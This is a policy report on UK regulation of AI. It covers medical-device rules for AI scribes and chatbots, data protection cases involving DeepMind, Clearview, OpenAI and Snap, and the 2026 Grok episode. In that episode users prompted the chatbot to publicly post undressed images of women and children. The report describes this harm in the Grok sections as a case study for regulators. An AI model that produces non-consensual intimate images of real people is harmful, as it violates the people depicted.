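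The most revealing of the guidance's nine worked examples are two scribes that work identically. One is not a device because its manufacturer says it summarises consultations, but the other is a device because its manufacturer says it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The MHRA has little choice under the law, because intended purpose depends on what the manufacturer claims. This is partly reasonable, since doctors may rely more heavily on a tool marketed as guiding their diagnoses. Even so, the second company could avoid device regulation by deleting that claim from its website, without making its patients any safer.

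The MHRA limits how far a company can avoid device regulation through careful wording. A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, for instance in a sales presentation. A scribe with a button for suggested diagnoses is a device even if a warning appears beside the button, and so is an agent that orders tests without asking the doctor. Manufacturers are also supposed to reassess a product each time they add a feature, which matters because a small change to its instructions could make the language model under a simple scribe suggest diagnoses.

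The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that a summary is never just a record, because the tool selects what to include and a doctor who reads the note months later may base a treatment on it. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* describes a further worry, that the tools compress the audio before transcribing it and discard whatever they classify as inessential. The MHRA replies that a clinician reviews every draft. MHRA (2026) presents the decision as a way to speed up the use of lower-risk tools that give clinicians more time with patients, and stresses that the decision did not change the law.

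Review is a good safeguard against wrong words but a poor one against omissions, because the doctor has to remember what is missing and she uses the tool to save time. The RCP expects blame for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals now that these products are outside device law. Its case for monitoring scribes is strong, but its case is weaker for putting all of them in class I, where manufacturers mostly assess their own products.

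General-purpose chatbots fit the usual definition of a medical device even less well. Someone with chest pain can ask one whether to call an ambulance, and the reply may do much the same job as a regulated symptom checker. But if the developer sells the chatbot as a general assistant, it has claimed no medical purpose and has no device to register. That label does little to limit the advice the chatbot gives. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (Weissman et al., 2025) tested two popular models on a range of clinical scenarios and readily obtained specific advice of a kind that would normally need FDA authorisation.

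Developers have also moved into health without claiming to provide medical care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand their test results and prepare for appointments, and let American users connect their medical records. It said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement would not settle whether the product is a medical device under the MHRA's approach, because the agency also considers what a reasonable user would expect from the way a company designs and presents a product. The MHRA could therefore argue that a dedicated health product is a medical device despite such a disclaimer, but it would have a much weaker case against an ordinary chatbot that gives the same answers.

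A company that builds a medical product on another developer's general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer, responsible for the whole device. Like the bank with the lending model, it must then vouch for a model it cannot inspect. It could write a change control plan for moving to new versions of the model, but only if the developer gives it enough notice to run the tests.

### What the regulators decided in 2025 and 2026

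The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, with Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, as chair and Henrietta Hughes as his deputy. In the consultation, 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, the response of the trade association techUK, reports that two-thirds of industry respondents also said the framework restricted innovation. The respondents were not a random sample, but it still matters that so many found the rules inadequate, some because they protect patients too little and others because they slow companies down.

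The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The central recommendation was to stop treating approval as a single event. New models would get staged authorisations, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A few well-prepared hospitals would first use a model under close supervision, and the manufacturer would earn wider permission with evidence from real patients. Manufacturers would monitor their devices continuously. The Commission also wanted change control plans (listed as Recommendation 6 in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*), fines for companies that break the law, and a public way to search for safety problems with a particular device.

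The government quickly accepted all 44 recommendations, on 6 October, but this did not change the law. The MHRA has until spring 2027 to consult on which software counts as a device and to publish a full timetable, and ministers will then need to make secondary legislation. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, thought the real test would be whether the NHS has the skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale required. Her point applies particularly to the L-plates, because the supervising hospitals would do much of the monitoring.

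The consultation will reopen the question of intended purpose. Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA wants to consider a product's functionality, design and context of use, and the Commission proposed regulating the medical functions inside a product that also does other things. The two identical scribes would then probably be regulated the same way. But a general-purpose chatbot's functions cover almost everything, so a test based on what a product can do might classify every capable language model as a medical device. The MHRA is considering exemptions for some software, which it will need to draw carefully.

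The MHRA will also explore voluntary "master files" for the AI models that medical devices are built on. The FDA already accepts similar files for materials and components. A supplier gives the regulator confidential technical information, and device manufacturers refer to it in their applications without seeing it. An AI developer could describe a model's training data and known weaknesses once, and the manufacturer of any scribe or diagnostic tool built on that model could refer to the file. This would give the MHRA information about the developer that financial regulators lack. But because filing would be voluntary, a developer that gets little of its income from hospitals may not do it.

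The FDA has been more inclined to loosen its rules. In July 2025 it warned the fitness band maker Whoop that a feature estimating blood pressure was an unauthorised device, although Whoop called it a wellness tool. In January 2026 it revised its guidance to leave more wellness products alone, including some that estimate blood pressure. It also relaxed its approach to software that gives doctors a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can check the reasoning. The FDA had authorised no mental health devices based on generative AI when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025. People were already discussing their mental health with general-purpose chatbots, whose developers had never applied for authorisation.

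### Approval for a model with no fixed purpose

Parts of this system could work for frontier AI developers. A law could require a developer to show that a model is acceptably safe before release, and let a regulator demand the evidence and refuse permission. Change control plans would be especially useful. Schuett and colleagues describe responsible capability scaling, in which a developer says in advance what safeguards particular test results would require. If a regulator had to approve the plan and could enforce it, the developer could no longer relax its own thresholds when a competitor released a better model.

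Device approval depends on judging whether a product is safe enough for its intended use, and that judgement is much harder to make for a general-purpose model. An assessor can say that the brain-scan software is safe enough because its job is narrow, and a few hundred scans show how well it does that job. No test set of any size could show the same for a model that people use for legal letters, chest pain and computer code. A regulator would have to test for specific harms, such as whether the model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. That is feasible, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test. Weighing risks against benefits also changes, because a patient bears most of the risks of a medical device and gets most of its benefits, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

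Clearance by similarity would be a poor substitute, because developers release a new frontier model for the abilities the last one lacked, and those are what a regulator most needs to examine.

Staged release transfers better to AI, at least for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can restrict who uses it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Approval at the point of sale would also come too late for a model that causes harm during development. Device law partly addresses this problem by requiring manufacturers in Great Britain to notify the MHRA 60 days before trying an uncertified device on patients, and the agency can object. No British regulator has an equivalent power over an AI developer's experiments.

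## Data protection regulators and AI developers

Data protection law is the strongest British example of regulation by principles. Its principles are legally binding and apply to every industry and technology, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can enforce them with large fines. The law covers a developer's experiments as well as its finished products, provided they involve personal data. A developer that copies web pages to train a model is using information about the people those pages mention, so the ICO can demand documents from the developer itself and order it to stop.

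### The seven principles

The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Britain kept a very similar version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Both define personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person, so a name in a news story counts, and so does a photograph of a face. Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller must follow seven principles:

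- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and tell people about it.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specified purposes and do not reuse it for incompatible ones.
- Data minimisation: use no more than the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: keep the data correct, and fix or delete errors.
- Storage limitation: do not keep people identifiable for longer than necessary.
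- Integrity and confidentiality: keep the data secure.
- Accountability: be able to prove all of this.

People also have rights over their data, including a limited right to have it erased. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of £20 billion, the limit would be £800 million. Foreign companies must comply too if they offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour there.

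### One article in the training data

Suppose a local newspaper reported in 2012 that police had arrested a builder called Daniel Price for fraud. A court later acquitted him, but a developer trains a language model on billions of web pages that include the report of his arrest and not his acquittal. The developer cannot ask everyone named on the web for consent, so it will probably rely on a legal basis called "legitimate interests", which means arguing that its reasons for using the data outweigh the effect on people like Price.

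Purpose limitation is hard to apply because a general-purpose model has no narrow purpose. The newspaper published Price's name to report a crime, whereas the developer wants the article as one more sample of written English. If the developer can define its purpose as "training AI", almost any use will fit and the principle will restrict very little, but if it has to list every use in advance, it cannot train a general-purpose model.

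Accuracy raises a different problem, because a language model generates likely sequences of words instead of looking up a record. If a user asks about Price, the model might reply that he went to prison, because stories about fraud arrests often end that way. The model has no file on Price for the developer to correct. The developer can warn users that answers may be wrong, but this answer would still be inaccurate.

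The developer can erase the stored article in minutes. But training on the article also slightly changed the model's billions of parameters, or numerical settings, and nobody can pick out the ones that hold Price's arrest. Training a new model without the article could take months, so a developer that received one valid request a day would never catch up. The developer is more likely to block answers about Price and leave the article out of its next model. The block gives him most of what he wants, but a differently worded question may get past it, and it may also stop answers about everyone else named Daniel Price.

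### The European board's opinion on AI models

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The authorities had no common position. The board answered three and a half months later in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion does not bind British regulators, but it interprets wording that the UK GDPR largely shares.

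The board first considered whether a trained model contains personal data, and concluded that developers cannot assume it is anonymous, because training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting data about the people in the training set, or of obtaining it by asking the model questions. The authorities must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. If a user can get the model to repeat the story of Price's arrest, his rights probably apply to the model as well as to the stored article.

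The board also accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interests if it passes a three-step test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot can qualify.
2. Using the data must be necessary. It is not necessary if the developer could reach the same goal in a less intrusive way, for example with less personal data.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. Their reasonable expectations matter here, and Price could hardly have expected in 2012 that a chatbot would one day discuss his arrest. The developer can improve its case with extra safeguards, such as removing names before training.

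The last question was how unlawful training affects later use of a model. If the model still contains personal data and the developer uses it, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach affects that use. A second company that deploys the model should first check how the developer trained it, and check more thoroughly where the risks are greater. A European bank therefore has a legal reason to ask its AI supplier about training data. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect that use.

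This last answer gives developers a reason to remove personal data, but it also lets them keep a model they built unlawfully, although they could still be fined for the training. The board also expressly did not analyse whether reusing data for training is compatible with the original purpose, which is one of the hardest questions about Price's article. Because so much depends on the individual case, a developer can learn from the opinion what evidence to prepare but not whether its model will pass, so Black's interpretive risk remains.

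### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In an early British case, the data came from a hospital rather than the web. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, agreed to let Google's AI company DeepMind process partial records of about 1.6 million patients. The trust wanted to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The patients included people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*.

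The investigation took a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Did Google and NHS break UK privacy law?*. On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients about the test. The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices, according to the announcement reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017). Streams could keep using the data. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes that the law then allowed a fine only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to prove.

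The ICO ruled against the hospital rather than DeepMind because the hospital was the controller and DeepMind was processing the records on its behalf. The GDPR has since placed some duties directly on companies in DeepMind's position, but a developer that processes data on a customer's instructions still has fewer duties than one that collects its own.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs of faces from websites and social media into a database. Police forces and other customers could upload a picture of a stranger to identify them. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and served an enforcement notice over its use of British residents' images.

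More than four years later, the courts are still deciding whether the ICO had the power to do this:

- In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled that it did not. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal accepted that the law could reach a company outside the UK, but found that Clearview's activities fell outside the kinds of processing the law covers.
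- In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. As the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains, it found that Clearview's processing related to the monitoring of people in the UK, and that selling to foreign police and government agencies did not exempt it.
- In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal let Clearview take the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

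Clearview argues in its appeal that it does not itself monitor anyone's behaviour, that its processing does not relate to monitoring by its customers, and that work for foreign states falls outside the law in any case. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, takes this outline from the charity Privacy International, which supports the ICO in the case. The charity argues that the whole appeal fails if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people.

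Even if the ICO eventually wins, it could take years. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the penalties were right. No court has yet considered either question. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business.

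Most chatbot developers could not easily use Clearview's defence. They offer their products to people in the UK, which brings them within the law whether or not they monitor people there. The case matters more for a developer that trains on British people's data and sells only abroad.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a fault in the service caused a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

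On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a list of changes. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. ChatGPT was back by the end of the month, and a national regulator had taken about four weeks to change how a leading developer treated its users.

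Punishing the company proved much harder. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the breach
- started training without identifying a legal basis
- told people too little about what it did with their data
- had no system for checking users' ages
- not run the public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023

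OpenAI also had to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that it provided a guarantee for the full amount.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI. It based its judgment on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads on cross-border cases (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it had sent Ireland the files on continuing breaches. The court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

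The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga note, in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, that the court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. On the court's reasoning, a foreign developer under investigation in one EU country could move the case to another by opening an office there. OpenAI is not a clear example, since it founded its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. The court had a sensible reason for its approach. If the choice of regulator depended on whether a breach had ended, nobody could be sure which regulator was in charge until a court had examined the breach.

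The judgment does not rule out another quick ban. The court noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people's rights. Regulators have a poor record of imposing lasting penalties. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes it in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count seems to leave out the €5 million fine the Garante imposed in 2025 on the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot.

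### Snap's My AI

The ICO's inquiry into Snap, the company behind Snapchat, concerned what a company must do before it releases a product. An organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first write a data protection impact assessment. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Outside product laws such as those for medical devices, this is probably the closest British law comes to requiring a safety assessment for a new AI system.

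Snap launched My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for everyone on 19 April. It had produced the first version of its data protection assessment only three days before the launch, according to Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*. The ICO opened an investigation in June, and on 6 October it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a warning that it might order Snap to stop processing data for the chatbot.

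Snap wrote four inadequate versions of its assessment before completing a revised one in November. The ICO accepted the revision and closed the case on 21 May 2024 without enforcement action. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market. But My AI stayed available throughout, and ordinary Snapchat users had had it for seven months when Snap finished the assessment. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on genAI enforcement* took the outcome as evidence that the ICO was keeping its promise to be a pro-innovation regulator, at least for now.

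### How long the cases took

| Case | Starting point | Regulator's decision | Lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free | Agreement with DeepMind, September 2015 | Ruling against the hospital, July 2017 | 21 months | Undertaking, no fine |
| Clearview AI | First major press report, January 2020 | Fine and enforcement notice, May 2022 | 28 months | Still under appeal |
| ChatGPT (ban) | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | Temporary ban, 30 March 2023 | 10 days | Suspended in return for changes |
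| ChatGPT (fine) | Launch, November 2022 | €15 million fine, November 2024 | 23 months | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Snap | Launch, February 2023 | Case closed, May 2024 | 15 months | Revised assessment, no order |

The ban was quick partly because the Garante did not have to prove its whole case first. It also worked because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could regain them by making a few changes. Clearview had stopped serving British customers before the ICO fined it, so it had no British business to protect and good reason to keep contesting the fine. A regulator's power over a foreign developer depends heavily on how much the developer wants to operate in that country.

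### Enforcement and its critics

The ICO has roughly 1,000 staff and regulates almost every organisation in the country, from hospitals to sports clubs. The Royal Free, Clearview and Snap cases led to one fine, which the ICO cannot collect while the appeal continues. The Italian fine was annulled, so the companies have so far paid no penalties in the four cases.

The ICO finds it easier to fine companies for simpler breaches. In November 2026 it fined Bluon Energy, a solar panel company, £105,000 for making 194,379 marketing calls to people who had registered not to receive them, or about 54 pence a call. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that one person who complained to the company was told that the ICO "could not do anything" to it. The ICO imposed the fine under a detailed rule in a separate law on electronic marketing, so it could count the calls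 and check the register without having to weigh Bluon's interests against anyone else's.

In November 2025 more than 70 academics, lawyers and campaign groups asked a Commons committee to investigate what they described as a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. They were particularly angry that the ICO had not formally investigated the Ministry of Defence over a leak of data about Afghans seeking refuge in Britain. The ICO replied that it had a range of powers and chose the ones that suited the problem.

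That describes the Snap case fairly, where a warning produced a better assessment more cheaply than a long court battle would have. But a company will be persuaded by a warning only if it believes a penalty might follow, and Clearview has shown other developers that a determined company can delay a penalty for years.

### The planned code on AI

The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as required by regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026), the code will cover the use of personal data in both developing and using AI.

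The code will have more legal weight than ordinary guidance. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases and that the ICO will have to consider it in enforcement decisions. Departing from the code will not in itself be an offence, but a developer that does so will need a good explanation. The code could therefore be more detailed than broad principles and more flexible than rigid rules. For instance, it might specify what a developer should do when someone like Price asks for personal data to be erased.

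The ICO's AI code of practice was still unfinished in August 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) predicted publication later in 2026, while Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reported no timetable even for a draft. An independent panel must consider the code before it goes to Parliament.

The ICO has consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions, which has no statutory force. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law on these decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". In DSIT's hiring case, the accountancy firm would have more freedom to let software reject Ms Smith, as long as it told her and let her challenge the result and have a person look at it. Firms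 can avoid these requirements if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. When the ICO looked at recruitment, it found that many organisations claimed to have human review but carried it out superficially or inconsistently.

In November 2026, guidance on AI agents was still to come, according to another Society for Computers & Law round-up. In a report on AI in online advertising, the ICO concluded that AI creates no new data protection obligations but changes how companies must meet existing ones.

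### Dangers that involve no personal data

The ICO can act against a developer only over personal data, however serious the danger is. If a developer trained a weak model on stolen hospital records, the ICO could order it to stop, even though the model would be useless to a criminal. But the ICO would have no grounds to prevent the release of a model that gives expert help with making a biological weapon if its developer had handled all personal data lawfully.

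Frontier developers train on so much web text that the ICO could probably find a reason to investigate any of them. It might want to use this power against a model it considered dangerous for other reasons, but it would have to identify a breach of data protection law and choose a remedy proportionate to that breach. The developer could then filter out names, rewrite its privacy notice and release a model that was just as helpful to someone making a weapon.

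Impact assessments look slightly more promising, because they must consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which go beyond privacy. But those risks still have to arise from the use of personal data. If a model helps someone carry out a biological attack, the harm to the victims comes from that help, whether or not the developer used their data.

Data protection law partly or wholly covers some other AI harms. Fake images of real people are personal data, which is how the ICO became involved in the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Italian authority issued a formal warning about such fakes, but addressed it to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante, 2026). If a criminal uses a model to steal a hospital's patient records, the hospital must report the breach and may have to show that its security was adequate. Data protection law does not require the model's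 developer to stop the model from helping the thief. The EU already had the GDPR when it decided it needed a separate law, the AI Act, for the risks of the most capable models.

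## The Grok image case and coordination between regulators

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that they could use Grok to undress people in photographs. They replied to a picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account on X publicly posted an altered version. The targets were women and children who had not consented. Elon Musk controlled both X and xAI, which develops Grok, so the same group made and spread the pictures.

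The harm fell within the remits of several bodies. A photograph of a real person is personal data, which the ICO regulates. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers the spread of illegal pictures on social networks. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, so the police also had a role.

### What the regulators, ministers and companies did

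| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom | Contacts X and gives it four days to explain itself | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| 7 January | ICO | Confirms that it has asked X and xAI for urgent information | Data protection law |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation into X | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| By 15 January | X | Says it has stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people | No regulator's order |
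| 3 February | ICO | Opens formal investigations into X and xAI | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 |
| 3 February | Ofcom | Explains why it cannot investigate images made in the standalone Grok service | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| 6 February | Ministers | An offence of creating such images, or asking for them, takes effect | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
| 16 February | Prime minister | Announces that chatbots will come under the illegal content duties | Amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill |
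| 29 April | Parliament | The bill becomes law | Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrows its investigation into X | Online Safety Act 2023 |

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X a week after first contacting the company. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* quotes Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, as saying that the public and the victims would "not accept any delay".

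Ofcom judges whether a platform has taken appropriate steps to keep illegal content away from people in the UK and to remove it quickly, not whether a particular picture should come down (Ofcom, 2026). A platform must also update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. This duty resembles the data protection assessment that Snap wrote late. It could matter a great deal for AI, because Ofcom can penalise a social network simply for adding an image generator without first considering how people might abuse it. In October 2026 Ofcom opened such a case against Meta, over whether the company had properly assessed a new Instagram feature before launch.

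According to the ICO (2026), its investigation covers Grok's development as well as its deployment, including whether the companies built in safeguards against harmful images. The law firm Macfarlanes calls this "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" in *X marks the spot*. Ofcom can impose the larger fine, up to £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If a company had £2 billion of revenue and all of it qualified, Ofcom could fine it up to £200 million and the ICO up to £80 million.

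X changed Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, much as OpenAI had changed ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian ban, but X's changes were incomplete. The trade publication The Media Leader pointed out that the restrictions depended partly on the user's location, so a paying user in a country where such pictures were legal could in theory still make one of somebody in Britain. It also cited reporting by The Verge that users could still easily get Grok to undress women in pictures.

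### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act applies to three kinds of service: those where users can encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that a chatbot is outside the Act if it interacts with only one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot generates.

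Suppose a man wants an undressed picture of a colleague. Ofcom's authority in January 2026 depended on how he went about it:

| What he does | What Ofcom could do |
|---|---|
| Asks the Grok account on X, which posts the picture in a reply | Investigate X over how it assessed the risk, limited the spread and removed the picture |
| Makes the picture in the standalone Grok app and keeps it | Nothing about its creation, but if it is pornographic, the app must keep children from seeing it |
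| Makes it in the app and shares it with other users of the app | Treat it as content covered by the Act |
| Makes it in the app and posts it on another social network | Hold that network to its duties, but not xAI |

In every row, the colleague is the victim and the same model makes the picture. The ICO's authority depends much less on the route, because every route uses a photograph of her.

Even the first row was less certain than it looks. Parliament designed the Act around material that users post, and City AM noted that the rules were unclear about images generated by the platform's own tools. Ofcom went ahead on the basis that X's duties applied. If it fines X, the company could obviously dispute whether they did.

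The pornography rules gave Ofcom some power over standalone Grok, but they protect children who might see a picture and do little for the person in it. By January Ofcom had already fined one AI "nudification" site, whose whole purpose was to undress people in photographs, for inadequate age checks.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, blamed the speed of technology, saying that "the legislation struggles to keep up" (Ziady, 2026, *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*). That is only part of the explanation, because Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The government had also told a Commons committee in early December 2025, weeks before the scandal, that it would look at how to regulate chatbots. Ministers knew about the problem, as DSIT had known in 2024 about the unclear responsibilities of general-purpose developers, but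 had not yet acted on it.

### How Parliament changed the law

The first change was already under way. Sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was illegal, but making one of an adult was not in itself an offence. The Society for Computers & Law notes in *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) that, from 6 February, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it unlawful to create or request such an image. That applies to the man in the example even if he never shows anyone the picture. But the law is aimed at the user, and police would have to learn of a picture he may have kept on his phone.

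According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates offences concerning AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these offences can apply to companies as well as individuals. The Act also introduces a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply. Like the senior managers regime, this liability gives particular people a reason to care whether the company complies.

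Starmer had announced in February that the bill would require chatbot providers to protect users from illegal content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the final Act instead lets the secretary of state make regulations about the risks of illegal AI-generated content. Chatbot providers acquire new duties only once ministers use that power. Shortly after the Act passed, the law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* that it expected them to do so.

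The new Act came less than four months after Ofcom's first letter, which is very fast for legislation. The government could amend a bill already before Parliament, and hardly anyone wanted to defend sexualised pictures of children. A proposal to regulate a model's ability to find security flaws would probably face more opposition, and there might be no suitable bill to amend.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, passed in the same week, shows how long the remaining steps can take. It gives ministers wider powers over children's use of online services, and the government has considered limiting children's access to chatbots. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* reports that ministers have 12 months from a progress statement to put the first regulations before Parliament. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and then have another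 six months.

Bringing a service within the Online Safety Act doesn't guarantee that its users will be safer. At a Lords hearing in November 2026, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report on the duties to protect children. Nine months after those duties took effect in July 2025, Ofcom had found no significant change in how much harmful content children encountered. Nine months is a short time to judge a large regime, but the finding is a reason not to assume that extending the Act to chatbots would solve the problem.

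### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom has used its powers to demand information from X, and in February and March its researchers tested X and the Grok account. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulators' decisions, lists the testing as a "behavioural audit". The researchers found that some pornography on X was visible to accounts that had not proved their users were adults, and X fixed this. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

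In October Ofcom dropped the children's duties from the investigation to concentrate on illegal content, and made no finding on them. In early December the case was still open and Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. X will have a right to respond to any provisional decision before Ofcom makes a final one, and could then appeal.

The ICO had not finished either. On 8 October it named ten large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that had changed how they handled personal data or promised to. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, explains that the ICO had chosen 11 companies for this programme, the other being xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI when it opened the formal investigation, which is understandable because a regulator would not want to negotiate with a company while building a case against it. But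 the developer accused of the most serious harm is the only one of the 11 that has made no commitments under the programme.

Ofcom got further with xAI by persuasion. In January the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, stopped users of the standalone service from generating or viewing pictures of real people in revealing clothes. According to Ofcom, the company later blocked people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the image generator, and prevented its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. These restrictions probably did more to protect potential victims than the formal investigations had by then. But SpaceXAI could reverse a restriction without breaching the Online Safety Act where Ofcom has no authority over the creation of a picture.

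Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports. In Britain, Ofcom would have to persuade a court that blocking X was appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm, and it reserves this step for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. A ban would also strain relations with the United States, where a State Department official compared the idea to Russian policy.

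### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Ofcom and the ICO coordinated their work on Grok through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom set up the forum in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The four members use it to share expertise, do joint research, plan work that affects more than one of them, and align their guidance. With Grok, Ofcom and the ICO could agree that Ofcom would examine how pictures spread on X while the ICO examined how the companies had used people's photographs. They published their announcements on the same day, and each explained the other's role.

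The forum is a voluntary arrangement with no powers of its own. It cannot investigate or fine a company, order one of its members to take a case, or settle a dispute between two of them. It also cannot extend a member's remit, so if Ofcom has no authority over a picture that somebody makes in private, the forum cannot give it that authority.

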